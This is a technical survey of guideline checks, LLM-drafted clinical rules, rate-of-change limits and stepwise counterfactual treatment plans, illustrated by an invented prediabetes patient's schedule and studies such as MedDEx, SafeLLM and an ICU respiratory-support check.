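For the example patient, the check stops at line 2 because nobody has calculated her cardiovascular risk. If a blood test lets her doctor estimate it at 9%, the check next stops at line 4 until someone measures her blood pressure while she is standing. If that is normal, the change to 121 reaches line 7, which adds a drug, and the change passes. The combined change, which ends at 138, fails at line 6.

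Lines 4 and 5 are not in the American guideline. Line 5 uses the lower end of the European target, and a clinic that preferred the American target would delete it.

In *From Guardrails to Compilers*, Zheng, Chua and colleagues propose coding only the parts of a guideline that are close to fixed rules and leaving people to handle the parts that need judgement. The paper describes a design without a working system. The design separates hard contraindications, which software should block, from softer norms, which a clinician may override by giving a signed reason. They suggest testing each set of rules on past patients to count how often it wrongly refuses or wrongly allows something. That test matters for the rule above, which has four ways to refer a patient. Zheng and colleagues cite evidence that doctors override about 90% of drug alerts that ignore the patient's circumstances.

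### Getting rules out of guideline text

Programmers have translated guidelines into computer rules by hand for decades, which is slow. LLMs can now do much of the drafting. *Guideline2Graph* (Kilic, Gurbuz and colleagues, 2026) splits a long guideline into sections, turns each into a small decision graph, and joins the graphs where they share a step. On one prostate guideline, the combined graph contained 87.5% of the connections it should have had, compared with 16.1% for earlier methods. Of the connections in the graph, 69.0% were correct, up from 19.6%. The remaining errors matter because a wrong connection can lead to the wrong treatment.

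Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *CPGPrompt*, used an LLM to turn three guidelines, on headache, low back pain and prostate cancer, into decision trees, which people then checked and corrected. The LLM's drafts sometimes miscounted criteria, for instance when a diagnosis needs two features out of three, and were less precise about conditions involving time.

A second program then went through each tree, asking the LLM GPT-4o a yes-or-no question at every branch. Another LLM had invented the 323 test patients from the same trees, so the test measured how well the program followed a tree, not whether the tree matched the guideline.

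The program identified every patient who needed a referral but was much worse at choosing the exact next step. On the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms, it reached 0.77 for prostate cancer, 0.72 for back pain and less than 0.5 for headache. The published figures imply that it referred 21 or 22 of 30 headache patients who needed no referral. Many of these patients' notes recorded that a symptom was absent, and the program tended to refer them anyway. Prostate cancer was easier because its guideline relies on laboratory thresholds.

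### Fixed rules against an LLM's reasoning

Once the rules exist, either ordinary code or an LLM can apply them. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 LLMs on 7,458 invented cases from 440 guidelines, with the guideline text provided. The best model reached the right decision in 75.8% of cases. When the models had to ask for the patient's details one question at a time, the best score was 45.4%. GPT-5.4 followed the guidelines' steps most closely but reached the right decision in only 63.1% of cases. Stronger models have since superseded all the leading models it tested.

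*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches directly. In its system, MedDEx, an LLM reads the record and fills in a fixed form. Ordinary code then uses the form to work out further facts, such as a cancer's stage, and applies the guideline to find the permitted options. The LLM then writes the recommendation, choosing among the options if more than one remains. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

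| Task | LLM applies the guideline | Fixed rules apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' cases, Qwen3-8B | 83.2 | 96.3 |
| Chen and colleagues' cases, Llama-3.1-8B | 74.3 | 92.2 |
| 7,747 multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-8B | 68.8 | 69.7 |
| Choosing the lung cancer scenario, same patient facts | 59.5 | 79.9 |

The two papers score Chen and colleagues' cases differently, so their percentages are not comparable. In the lung cancer task, the best result from several ways of prompting the LLM was 59.5%. Asking it to reason step by step did not help.

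On the multiple-choice questions, the rules made almost no difference because they often left several options open and the LLM still had to choose among them. A clinic that lets an LLM choose among permitted options can expect the same result, since the rules exclude bad choices but do little to improve the final one. The rules did save time, with MedDEx taking 1.1 seconds per question compared with 152 seconds for a system in which several LLMs interact.

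These models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the strongest current ones would probably narrow the gap. Fixed rules would still have the advantage of always giving the same answer for the same form, by steps that a doctor can read.

Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, use rules to train an LLM. They extracted 4,750 candidate recommendations from 841 American guideline documents and kept 3,796, dropping duplicates and those that named no concrete action or did not fit the form "if this, then that". They turned 2,793 of these 3,796 into short computer programs, then ran the programs on invented patients to produce nearly 10,000 questions with answers. Many of the questions ask how the recommendation would change if one fact about the patient were different.

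Training on these raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average score on four medical benchmarks from 53.3% to 58.9%. For a test more relevant to a guideline filter, Shen and colleagues used guidelines that the model had not seen in training. They took 100 patients and edited one fact about each so that the correct recommendation changed. The original model got both versions right for 35 patients, a model trained on questions and answers drawn directly from guideline text for 41, and MedGuideX for 51. MedGuideX's recommendations were correct in 68% of all cases, but its written reasoning was sound in only about 60%, so some correct recommendations came from faulty reasoning. Two physicians usually preferred its explanations to those of GPT-5, but the selection of cases favoured MedGuideX.

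Half of the edited pairs is far too few for a safety check. Also, once the rules are in an LLM's weights, nobody can read them there, and changing one requires retraining.

### A guideline check in intensive care

Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, combined a guideline check with a model that predicts the effects of treatment. The patients were in intensive care in San Diego between 2016 and 2023 and at high risk of needing a breathing tube. Doctors had started each patient on one of two gentler supports, high-flow oxygen through the nose or ventilation through a mask. A counterfactual model, here meaning one that estimates outcomes under treatments the patient did not receive, predicted the risk of needing a tube under each support. It recommended the support with the lower risk unless the two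 risks were within 0.1 percentage points of each other.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from 2024, then received that recommendation, the factors behind it, recent measurements, three days of clinical notes and a summary of two guidelines. One of the rules favours mask ventilation for a flare-up of chronic lung disease in which carbon dioxide has built up and made the blood acidic. The system is designed to block a recommendation that breaks a rule, correct it to a permitted one, or defer to the guideline's default or a clinician when evidence is weak or data are missing. If the rules permit both types of support, it follows the counterfactual model's estimate. Lu, Miller and colleagues do not report how often the system deferred.

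Across 1,261 stays, the check reduced the recommendations for mask ventilation from 891 to 759 and for nasal oxygen from 252 to 205. Cases with no preference rose from 118 to 297. The study then compared patients who happened to receive the recommended support with those who did not.

| Final recommendation | Needed a tube, received the recommended support | Needed a tube, received the other support |
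|---|---|---|
| Mask ventilation | 58 of 274 (21.2%) | 139 of 485 (28.7%) |
| Nasal oxygen | 46 of 188 (24.5%) | 9 of 17 (52.9%) |

The abstract reports a 97% higher risk of intubation for patients who did not get the recommended nasal oxygen. That figure compares 17 patients, nine of whom were intubated, with the whole group's rate of 26.8%. If four of the nine had avoided intubation, the rate among the 17 would have been 29%.

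After adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses, organ failure and a risk score, patients who received the recommended mask ventilation had 0.66 times the odds of needing a breathing tube. The odds ratio was 0.68 for the counterfactual model without the LLM, so the guideline check barely changed this result.

None of this shows that following the advice helped. Doctors chose the treatments, for reasons that the adjustments may not capture. The LLM had also read the treating team's notes, and 92% of the patients for whom it recommended nasal oxygen received it, so it may partly have been predicting what the team would do. The 17 exceptions may have looked worse at the bedside. Most of the patients had also supplied data used to train the counterfactual model. Lu, Miller and colleagues call the findings associational. A trial that gave the advice to some doctors at random would test whether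 it helps.

Three critical care physicians reviewed 20 cases, chosen to be varied and difficult. The recommendation matched the guidelines in 19, but the physicians' overall verdict agreed with it in only 13. They judged that errors in two of the cases could cause severe harm or death. The LLM had missed reasons for some patients to avoid a mask, such as vomiting blood, confusion or right-sided heart failure. The researchers had deliberately given such reasons little emphasis in the LLM's instructions, because many need a check at the bedside. They plan to have clinicians go through a list of them, but until that list exists, a recommendation can match the guidelines and still be dangerous.

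### Copying the guideline's own words

The reviewers also found that the LLM's explanations left out something important in six of the 20 cases and contained wrong statements in three. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) prevents invented wording by numbering the lines of the guideline and having the LLM return only the numbers of the relevant lines. Ordinary code then prints those lines word for word.

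The test used 96 questions about a London hospital's short guidelines for acute care. The selected lines contained 94% of the words in the reference answers. Clinicians rated 95.8% of the answers relevant and found no major omissions, though 29% included more than the question needed. When the LLM instead had to pick the smallest safe set of sentences, 16.7% of the answers had major omissions.

The method worked less well on long documents. On national guidelines averaging more than 5,000 words, one model's answers averaged 441 words, while the reference answers averaged 28. Another method, in which the LLM drafts an answer from memory and then looks for supporting sentences, usually recovered more of the medical terms. Exact copying also doesn't ensure that the LLM picked the right lines. Ive and colleagues did not test tables or flowcharts, which hold many of a guideline's thresholds.

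*DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an LLM write freely and checks the text afterwards. The system reports a patient's one-year risk of type 2 diabetes with citations to the ADA's guidelines. It then applies fixed checks and has an LLM judge whether the sources support the report's statements.

### Errors that remain

The blood pressure rule needs eight facts about the patient. If a program reads each correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all eight right only 85% of the time. In the MedDEx experiments, the researchers kept the rules the same but replaced the fixed form with a free-text summary and let the LLM guess the cancer's stage. The share of patients sent to the right part of the guideline fell from 67.0% to 24.7%.

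Missing data can cause the same harm less visibly. CPGPrompt's questions allow only yes or no, so a note that never mentions fainting has to count as one or the other. It is safer to allow a third answer, "unknown", that leads to a referral, as in line 2 of the blood pressure rule.

Outdated editions of a guideline cause errors that look like correct answers. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026), which also trains an LLM on guidelines, lists fluent but outdated recommendations among the main risks. An example in the MedGuideX paper uses a 2010 guideline on exercise and type 2 diabetes. With coded rules, a clinic can replace one line and rerun the rules on past patients to see whose advice changes. Line-number copying needs only the new document for an update, but it will copy an old document just as accurately.

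Rules can also fail where an LLM may not. If a nurse recorded the example patient's fall as "tripped at home, bruised hip" in the notes and left the falls field at "none", line 4 would find no fall and the change to 121 would pass. An LLM reading the notes would probably catch the fall, but it might also misread "no falls since June" in another patient's notes and refer that patient unnecessarily.

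One sensible design has the LLM read the notes and fill in the form, quoting the sentence that supports each entry, while fixed rules apply the guideline. A nurse can check eight quoted sentences in a minute or two and correct a wrong entry before it leads to a wrong drug.

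## How fast, in what order and for how long

A change that satisfies every guideline rule still needs a schedule before it is a plan. Someone has to decide when each action starts, how fast each measurement may change, and when the advice expires.

### Horizon, duration and test delay

The example patient's 30% risk covers the five years from the day of her measurements, and losing 6.3 kg would take some months of that period. The tests add a further delay. HbA1c reflects about three months of blood sugar, so if she changed her diet today and had the test a month later, about half of the result would still come from the weeks before the change.

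The score leaves out the extra risk she carries until she reaches her target. Suppose that her risk is spread evenly over the five years, and that it falls from the 30% level to the 20% level only on the day she reaches the target. A five-year risk of 30% means about 7.1 new cases a year for every 100 women still free of diabetes, and 20% means about 4.5. If the change takes six months, her risk over the five years from today is 21%. If it takes two years, the risk is 24%.

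Trials of lifestyle courses avoid this error because they count new cases from the day participants joined, including the months when they were still losing weight. The 58% reduction in new cases in the Diabetes Prevention Program therefore already reflects that delay.

### A plan as a path

A counterfactual explanation gives one altered set of measurements. A plan needs a series of them, one for each step, with an action behind every move:

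$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{cost}(a_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_t = F(x_{t-1}, a_t), \quad x_t \in S, \quad |x_{t,k} - x_{t-1,k}| \le r_k, \quad f(x_T, \text{age}_T) < 20\%$$

In step t, which might be a month, the patient takes the actions a_t, and her measurements change from x_{t−1} to x_t. F stands for causal equations, such as those linking her weight to her HbA1c and blood pressure. S is the set of safe values, and r_k is the most that measurement k may change in one step. The last condition requires a low-risk prediction at her age at the end of the plan. An ordinary counterfactual search has a single step, doesn't limit how fast measurements change and doesn't account for ageing.

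The speed limits determine how short the plan can be, and ageing makes a long plan harder to complete. Requiring every step to be safe also reveals problems that checking each change separately would miss. Suppose her doctor's floor of 125 mmHg for systolic pressure still applies, and a drug brings her to 128 in the tenth week, when she has lost 2.4 kg. By the earlier (invented) equations, losing the remaining 3.9 kg lowers her pressure by another 4 mmHg, to 124. Neither the drug nor the weight loss would take her below the floor alone, but together they do unless somebody lowers the dose.

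### Limits on speed

The clearest limit on speed is for correcting low blood sodium. According to *Overcorrection of severe hyponatremia, osmotic demyelination syndrome, and mortality*, brain cells adapt to low sodium by shedding salts and other dissolved substances to keep from swelling, and they need time to regain them. If doctors raise the sodium too fast, water leaves the cells and they shrink. In some patients this leads to osmotic demyelination, damage to the insulation around nerve fibres.

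The *Consensus recommendations on the diagnosis and treatment of hyponatremia* (2024), from Austria, allow serum sodium to rise by at most 8 mmol/L in any 24 hours. *Hypotonic Hyponatremia* gives guideline limits of 10 mmol/L over 24 hours and 18 mmol/L over 48. A model might correctly predict a lower risk of death for a patient if their sodium were 135 mmol/L instead of 110. Under the Austrian limit, that change would take more than three days.

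Specialists now dispute these limits. Gomes (2026), in *Hyponatremia and the risk of Osmotic Demyelination Syndrome*, points to large observational studies in which demyelination was rare and did not always follow a fast correction. *Osmolality (mosmol/kg H2O) versus osmolarity (mosmol/L)* cites a meta-analysis of 16 cohorts, with 11,811 patients, in which correction slower than 8 mmol/L a day was associated with higher mortality. Doctors may have corrected the sickest patients more slowly, so these studies don't prove that faster correction prevents deaths, but they show that a slow plan isn't automatically the safe one. The right speed also depends on how long the sodium has been low, which a model given only today's value can't determine.

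Rapid falls in HbA1c can harm nerves and eyes. In *Treatment-Induced Neuropathy of Diabetes*, Draghici, Mosorescu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 47 publications on 219 patients who developed nerve damage, usually with severe pain, after their blood sugar improved quickly. The usual diagnostic criteria are a fall in HbA1c of at least 2 percentage points in three months and symptoms within eight weeks of that fall. In the single-patient reports, the median fall was 7.3 points. Of the 32 single-patient reports that gave an outcome, 8 described complete recovery and 21 described partial recovery.

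*Updates in diabetic peripheral neuropathy* cites a study in which 10.9% of 954 people with diabetes met the criteria for treatment-induced neuropathy. The rate in ordinary practice is probably far lower, since *Treatment-Induced Neuropathy of Diabetes* gives a figure of up to 10% for patients referred to specialist neuropathy clinics.

If a clinic used the 2-point criterion to limit how fast it corrects patients, it would have only weak evidence that smaller falls are safe, because the criterion defines the condition and nobody with a smaller fall can count as a case. Draghici and colleagues say that case reports cannot establish cause, that no guideline covers prevention, and that gradual, monitored correction "may be reasonable" for people at high risk.

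The evidence on eyes is better because some of it comes from a randomised trial. *Retinal Outcomes in Diabetes* reports that in SUSTAIN-6, which tested the GLP-1 drug semaglutide in people with type 2 diabetes, 3.0% of patients on the drug had complications of diabetic eye disease, against 1.8% on placebo. *Diabetes and the Retina* reports that these complications were especially common in people who already had eye disease, took insulin and saw their HbA1c fall by more than 1.5 points, whether they took semaglutide or placebo. This suggests that the speed of the fall contributed to the complications, but the trial did not grade eye disease in a standard way at the start, and the drug may also have a direct effect. A trial designed to examine the question should finish in 2027.

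A man with an HbA1c of 11% whose counterfactual explanation puts him at 7% needs at least six months to get there if the limit is 2 points every three months. If he has eye disease and his doctor allows 1.5 points every 16 weeks, he needs about ten months. But high blood sugar does damage in the meantime. In the analyses that *Diabetes and the Retina* cites, one extra patient had worsening eye disease for every 77 treated, while the drugs prevented one major cardiovascular event for every 44.

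According to *GLP-1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*, guidance therefore mostly recommends eye checks rather than withholding treatment. *Divergent ocular safety profiles of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists* reports that the temporary worsening occurs in the first 16 to 26 weeks, so a plan should schedule the checks then. The example patient, who hopes to go from 6.3% to 6.15%, is far from any of these limits.

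Losing the 18.5 kg in her BMI-only counterfactual in 12 weeks would mean losing about 1.5 kg a week, while doctors commonly advise 0.5 to 1 kg. Rapid weight loss is an established cause of gallstones, and the GLP-1 review cites a meta-analysis of 76 trials in which the drugs raised the risk of gallbladder and bile duct disease by 37%, and by more in the weight-loss trials.

To lose 6.3 kg in 26 weeks, she needs to lose only 0.24 kg a week. That is close to the Diabetes Prevention Program's goal of 7% in about 24 weeks. It is also close to the average pace in the main tirzepatide trial, where losing a fifth of body weight over 72 weeks would mean 0.25 kg a week for her. At that pace, losing the 18.5 kg would take her almost a year and a half.

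### Searching step by step

Some methods search for the whole route and not just its end. Small, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse*, applied one to intensive care, where a model predicted whether a patient was ready to leave. They trained the model on patients from Bristol and from an American database. Their program, LocalFACE, works in three stages:

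1. It moves from the patient towards similar patients with better predictions until it reaches someone the model calls ready.
2. It collects real patients who lie along the way and links those with plenty of other patients between them.
3. It finds the shortest route through these links.

It found a route for each of the 2,806 test patients, in under half a second on average. One patient had a fever and was on a ventilator. The route lowered the patient's temperature and blood bicarbonate and took them off the ventilator, which is roughly what a doctor would try to do.

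Another, stranger route shortened the time the patient had already spent in intensive care and included briefly putting the breathing tube back at the sixth step. Small and colleagues accept that nobody can act on the length of stay, but think this change might prompt a doctor to ask why day 3 would have looked different. They also note that patients sometimes need the tube again.

Both oddities arise because neighbouring points on the route can come from different people, so a step from one to the next may be a change that no single patient ever made. The steps also have no duration, and the data don't include drugs or organ support, which are what doctors would change.

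Asemota and Hooker, in *Using Longitudinal Data for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, compare each proposed change with changes observed within individual patients. They built a library of real four-hour changes by subtracting each hospital patient's measurements on admission from those taken four hours later. A proposed change scores well if it lies close to several in the library. They then used DiCE to generate ways to lower patients' predicted risk of acute respiratory failure. When DiCE could alter any of the 1,350 inputs, 74% of its suggestions included a change that the library did not contain, and about half altered something like the hospital ward or the patient's religion. When it could alter only vital signs, every suggestion was plausible, but it found one for only 120 of 229 patients.

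A library of this kind limits how fast values can change without anyone having to write a rule. However, the changes it records were not necessarily safe. If one patient's sodium rose by 15 mmol/L in a day, the library would include that rise, which would then count as plausible for the next patient.

### When one year's illness affects the next

An illness in one period changes what can happen in later ones. The group whose earlier program proposed "no hypertension" for an 83-year-old woman has since written rules against such changes. *Sequential Counterfactual Inference for Temporal Clinical Data* (Cheng, Azhir and colleagues, 2026) splits the records of 2,723 COVID-19 patients into periods before, between and after their infections. An altered record must satisfy three rules. A chronic diagnosis, once present, stays in every later period. A measurement may improve only if an earlier treatment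 could have improved it. The later periods must be reasonably likely given the earlier ones.

Cheng and colleagues report that 57.3% of the patients would need at least one implausible change under ordinary methods, mostly because a chronic diagnosis had persisted. They got this figure by counting the patients whose records contain something that a search could wrongly remove, not by running an ordinary search, so it is closer to an upper limit than to a failure rate. The second rule is also too strict in places, because it counts a fall in glucose as implausible unless the patient had been taking insulin, although diet or metformin can lower glucose too.

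Their example of an effect that unfolds over time starts with chronic kidney disease. Among patients with no earlier sudden kidney injury, 6.8% of those with chronic kidney disease had one after COVID-19, compared with 3.0% of those without the disease. Heart failure developed in 16.4% of the patients who had such an injury and 13.8% of those who did not.

The second difference could easily be due to chance, since only 232 patients had the injury. Even if it is real, 3.8 extra injuries per 100 patients, each adding 2.6 percentage points of heart failure risk, would add only about 0.1 cases of heart failure per 100 patients. Treating the kidneys early may still be wise, but this possible effect on heart failure is a poor reason to do it.

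The method uses associations in the records to learn how effects carry forward in time, and Cheng and colleagues say that these associations need not be causal. Among their patients with diabetes, 19.3% of those on insulin later had high glucose, compared with 13.9% of those not on it, because doctors give insulin to sicker people. A program that treated this association as an effect of insulin would predict that starting insulin raises blood sugar.

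Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, instead start with a course of treatment that has already taken place and ask which changes to at most k decisions would have led to a better result. Their program starts from the last session. For each level of illness and each number of changes still allowed, it works out the best result still possible, then does the same for the session before. To estimate how this particular patient would have responded, it keeps the element of chance consistent with what really happened.

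They applied it to 73 people with depression who had up to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. Each decision was the therapist's choice of theme for a session. For most patients, the best alternative would have improved the result only slightly, but for 20% of patients the improvement would have been more than 3%. For one patient, three changes would have improved the result by 9.5%. The program mostly replaced sessions on questioning negative thoughts with sessions on taking up activities again, starting when the depression had begun to worsen. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this sensible, because questioning thoughts is very hard for someone with severe symptoms.

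The program described each patient only by a severity score in five bands, and it estimated the effect of each theme from the same 73 people. If a therapist chose a theme because of something the patient said, that would bias the estimates. The program is best suited to a review meeting, where a doctor can reject a suggestion for reasons missing from the record.

### Advice that expires

Suppose a later version of the example patient's model added 0.05 to z for each year of age past 62. Her risk today would still be 30%, but every change would lose some of its effect as she aged:

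| Change | Today | After one year | After two years | Passes 20% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDL, blood pressure or HbA1c alone | 19.9% | 20.8% | 21.6% | 4 weeks |
| Weight alone (18.5 kg) | 19.9% | 20.7% | 21.5% | 8 weeks |
| Combined change | 18.9% | 19.6% | 20.4% | 17 months |

The weight-only change takes about 74 weeks at the pace of the tirzepatide trial, so it would expire more than a year before she completed it. If we count the knock-on effects, she needs to lose about 0.6 kg more for each year she ages.

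De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) study this problem in general in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*. They model a person's inputs as a process over time, with a causal graph and some randomness, and assume that the action takes effect some time after the person gets the advice. In their simplest example, an input drifts steadily downwards, so the change needed to reach the good outcome grows with every period of delay. Advice for people of a given type can fail when the process has a trend, but they prove that it stays optimal when there is none.

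Asking for a bit more than necessary leaves a margin, but De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed margin, some trend and delay will use it up. The combined change has a margin of 0.073 in z, which lasts 17 months. Calculating new advice later doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the new action also takes time, and the requirement may have changed again by the time it is finished.

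Their own method forecasts the state the person is likely to be in when the action takes effect. It draws many possible futures from the forecast and looks for one action that works even in the worst of them. They tested it on data about loans, income and reoffending after adding artificial trends.

On the loan data, all methods gave mostly valid advice at the time of issue, though De Toni and colleagues' method was slightly worse than several others. Fifty time steps later, 72% of its advice was still valid, compared with 39% for the next best method, but its results varied widely between runs. On the reoffending data, it had fallen behind one simpler method after fifty steps because its forecast underestimated the trend. These tests did not involve patients or real records of people acting on advice, which the researchers say are hard to obtain.

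A clinic knows exactly how old a patient will be next July, but it has to forecast her other trends, such as a gradual rise in weight, and the forecast may be wrong. Regular reviews work better for patients than for loan applicants, whom a lender either approves or refuses. If a patient has lost 4 kg by a review and needs to lose another 0.3 kg because of her age, the first 4 kg still count.

### Plans that people follow only partly

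A patient who agrees to a plan will usually do only part of it. The random-noise tests by Chukwu and colleagues imitate this. On one set of heart traces, when the noise was 0.4 times the signal's normal variation, fewer than 40% of the counterfactuals from two methods still reached the target prediction. The model still labelled the original traces correctly more than 65% of the time with three times as much noise. For a third method, the share of counterfactuals that reached the target fell only gradually as noise increased, probably because the method copies whole stretches from a real recording.

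Nobody can carry out a heart trace, so this is only a loose test of how people follow advice. People also tend to walk less than planned, rather than randomly more or less, and such lapses affect later measurements. Chukwu and colleagues give the example of a patient with diabetes who eats fewer carbohydrates at one meal, which also affects her blood sugar at the next measurement. A program should therefore apply the change at one point and work out its later effects before running the model to get a prediction.

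The combined change lowers the example patient's z by 0.609 and she needs a fall of 0.536, so she has to achieve at least 88% of the change. If she achieves 80%, her predicted risk is 20.8%, which is still above the target. With the single changes, she can fall short by almost nothing. To work at 80% adherence, a plan should aim for a fall of 0.67. By weight loss alone, including its knock-on effects, that means losing 7.9 kg instead of 6.3 kg.

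### A schedule for the example patient

Like her model, the schedule below is invented, and a real one would need her own doctor's input. The goal is to lose 6.3 kg, or 7% of her weight, because the trial's course aimed for 7%. She and her doctor had guessed that she could lose 5 kg in a year without a course, so the schedule includes a date for checking which figure is closer.

| Date | What she or her doctor does | What they check |
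|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | She starts a lifestyle course and 50 minutes a week of cycling or water exercise, which are easier on the knees. If she takes ibuprofen, her doctor looks for an alternative | Weight (90 kg), pressure sitting and standing, how the fall happened, kidney function and potassium. Two weeks of home blood pressure readings begin |
| 25 January | If the readings confirm hypertension and her standing pressure holds up, she starts one drug at a low dose, such as an ACE inhibitor | Ten-year cardiovascular risk |
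| 8 February | She continues, adding 10 minutes of exercise each week | Potassium and kidney function on the drug |
| 22 February | Her doctor raises the dose only if her systolic pressure is 130 or more and she has had no dizziness | Pressure sitting and standing |
| 22 March | She reaches 150 minutes a week | Pressure, allowing for the weight still to come off |
| 12 April | They keep the goal or change it | Weight (about 86.9 kg expected), HbA1c |
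| 12 July | They agree the next stage | Weight (83.7 kg expected), HbA1c, pressure, and the risk score at her age on that day |
| 10 January 2028 | They make a new plan | The same, with the current model and guidelines |

The order matters most in January, when her doctor looks into the fall before prescribing the drug. The April HbA1c test comes 13 weeks after the start because an earlier one would mostly reflect her old habits. The test is meant to catch a rise. It can't confirm the hoped-for drop of 0.15 points, because results can differ by that much even when nothing has changed. She compares weekly averages of her weight because a loss of 0.24 kg a week is smaller than the normal difference between two mornings.

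The plan also needs rules for stopping or changing course:

- If she faints or falls, or her systolic pressure drops by 20 mmHg or more when she stands, she calls the clinic the same day and her doctor reviews the drug.
- Two sitting readings below 125 mean a lower dose. This is likeliest in June or July, as the weight loss adds to the drug's effect.
- If her potassium goes above 5.5 mmol/L, she stops the ACE inhibitor and her doctor chooses another class.
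- Knee pain that lasts into the next day, twice in a row, takes her exercise back to the previous week's amount.
- A loss of more than 1 kg a week for four weeks needs an explanation. She may be eating too little, or she may be ill, and untreated diabetes itself causes weight loss.
- If she has lost less than 1.6 kg by 12 April, half of what the schedule expects, the goal becomes 5 kg by January 2028, and she and her doctor discuss adding a drug.
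- An HbA1c of 6.5% or more calls for a second test. If that confirms diabetes, the plan ends, because her model predicts the onset of a disease she would already have.

If all goes well and her systolic pressure is 129 in July, the age-adjusted model will give her a risk of 16.6% and label her low risk. Without the drug, the same weight loss would have left her at 20.4%. Most of the difference comes from a drug that may have done little to lower her risk of diabetes, so her doctor should keep testing her blood sugar every year, whatever the label.

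## Turning the chosen change into a plan for a patient

The example patient's schedule has dates, checks and rules for stopping, but she still needs a version she can follow at home. A clinic with hundreds of patients like her needs a way to produce one for each. Software can do part of this by ranking the actions open to a patient and having an LLM put the result into words. Some researchers also let the LLM choose the change.

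### What a usable plan states

A plan needs to state each action, its amount, its start and review dates, a rule for stopping or changing it, and who is responsible for it. The table shows these details for the blood pressure drug in the example patient's schedule.

| Part | In her plan | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Take an ACE inhibitor every day | She has a target of 129 mmHg and no means of reaching it |
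| Amount | A low dose, which her doctor raises only if her systolic pressure is still 130 or more | She gets too much or too little |
| Start | 25 January, after two weeks of home readings | She starts before anyone has looked into her fall |
| Review | 8 February, potassium and kidney function | Her potassium rises, which she can't feel |
| Stopping rule | Stop if potassium goes above 5.5 mmol/L; lower the dose after two sitting readings below 125 mmHg | She takes the same dose in July, when weight loss has already lowered her pressure |
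| Responsible person | Her doctor prescribes; a named nurse books the blood test and phones her with the result | Each assumes that the other has done it |

A list of target values contains none of these parts. In *SenseCF*, Soumma, Arefeen and colleagues (2025) had an LLM alter the records of people a model had labelled highly stressed. For an 81-year-old with an average blood sugar of 211 mg/dL, the LLM proposed lowering it to 180 mg/dL, raising deep sleep from 30% to 35% of the night, and raising REM sleep from 15% to 20%. The researchers call these changes clinically actionable and mention better sleep habits and tighter blood sugar control.

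Patients can't choose to have more deep sleep, and 30% is already a lot at age 81. The blood sugar target is more sensible, since an average of 180 mg/dL corresponds to an HbA1c of about 7.9%, which meets the American Diabetes Association's relaxed goal for older people with several illnesses. But a doctor would probably reach it by changing the patient's drugs. The study did not let the LLM change medication, so the LLM could suggest a good target but not the most likely way to reach it.

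### A health age built from hazard ratios

Google Research's coaching system (Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues, 2026) starts from actions. It uses Fitbit wristband data and has four parts: a health score, a forecasting model, a ranking of possible changes, and an LLM that writes a 12-week plan.

The score is a "health age". It relies on hazard ratios, which compare how often people in two groups fall ill over the same period. A ratio of 1.20 means 20% more often. The system takes a published hazard ratio for each of four measurements and converts them into years:

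$$\Delta\text{Age} = \frac{1}{0.1}\sum_i w_i \ln(\text{HR}_i)$$

The 0.1 is used because the risk of death rises roughly 10% with each year of age, so a hazard ratio of about 1.1 adds one year. The weights $w_i$ are below 1 because the measurements overlap. People who walk more also tend to have a slower pulse, so adding up the full ratios would count part of the same benefit twice.

Suppose the example patient wore a wristband for a few weeks and it recorded the (invented) readings below. "Active minutes" are minutes with a raised heart rate, and vigorous minutes count double.

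| Measurement | Her reading | Hazard ratio | Weight | Years added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting heart rate | 72 beats per minute | 1.10 | 0.71 | 0.7 |
| Steps | 4,000 a day | 1.67 | 0.48 | 2.4 |
| Sleep | 6.5 hours a night | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Active minutes | 60 a week | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 |

Her health age would be about 65, three years above her real age, mostly because of her steps. Walking 9,000 steps a day would lower it by three years. Reaching 150 active minutes a week by cycling, which is easier on her knees, would lower it by half a year, plus any effect from a change in her pulse. The four measurements leave out her weight, blood pressure and HbA1c, so most of the changes in her own plan would barely affect her health age.

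Lee and colleagues tested the score on 18,423 people in All of Us, an American research programme, who had no hypertension, type 2 diabetes or cardiovascular disease at the start. After eight years, 79.3% of those whose health age was above their real age were still free of all three, compared with 82.4% of the others.

Adding the score to age, sex and BMI improved predictions slightly, raising the C-index from 0.649 to 0.654. The C-index is the share of pairs in which a model gives the higher risk to the person who falls ill first.

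Each extra year of health age was associated with about 2% more new diagnoses, roughly the same as a year of real age in the same analysis. A year is therefore a fair unit, but a health age four years lower corresponds to only about 8% fewer diagnoses. A patient told she could be "four years younger" would probably expect a larger benefit.

### Forecasting 12 weeks

The second part, SensorWM, predicts how a person's measurements would change under different habits. It separates actions, namely steps, sleep and minutes of cardio exercise, from everything else the wristband records, such as resting heart rate, breathing rate and sleep stages. A neural network compresses each week's other measurements into a code of 128 numbers, z, and the model calculates the next week's code from the last two:

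$$z_{t+1} = z_t + F(z_t, a_t)\,(z_t - z_{t-1})$$

Here $a_t$ stands for the week's actions, and F is a matrix that a second network produces from the current code and those actions. The model uses F to transform the change between the last two weeks into the next change. It repeats this step on its own predictions until it has covered 12 weeks, and a simple decoder converts the codes back to units such as beats per minute.

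The researchers trained it on 2.28 million weeks of data from 96,957 Fitbit users. They tested it by giving it the first two weeks of a person's record and that person's later habits. It explained 88% of the variation in resting heart rate, compared with 70% for assuming that the last reading would continue. This is a good forecast given the habits people actually had, but a plan depends on what would happen if they changed those habits, which the test did not measure.

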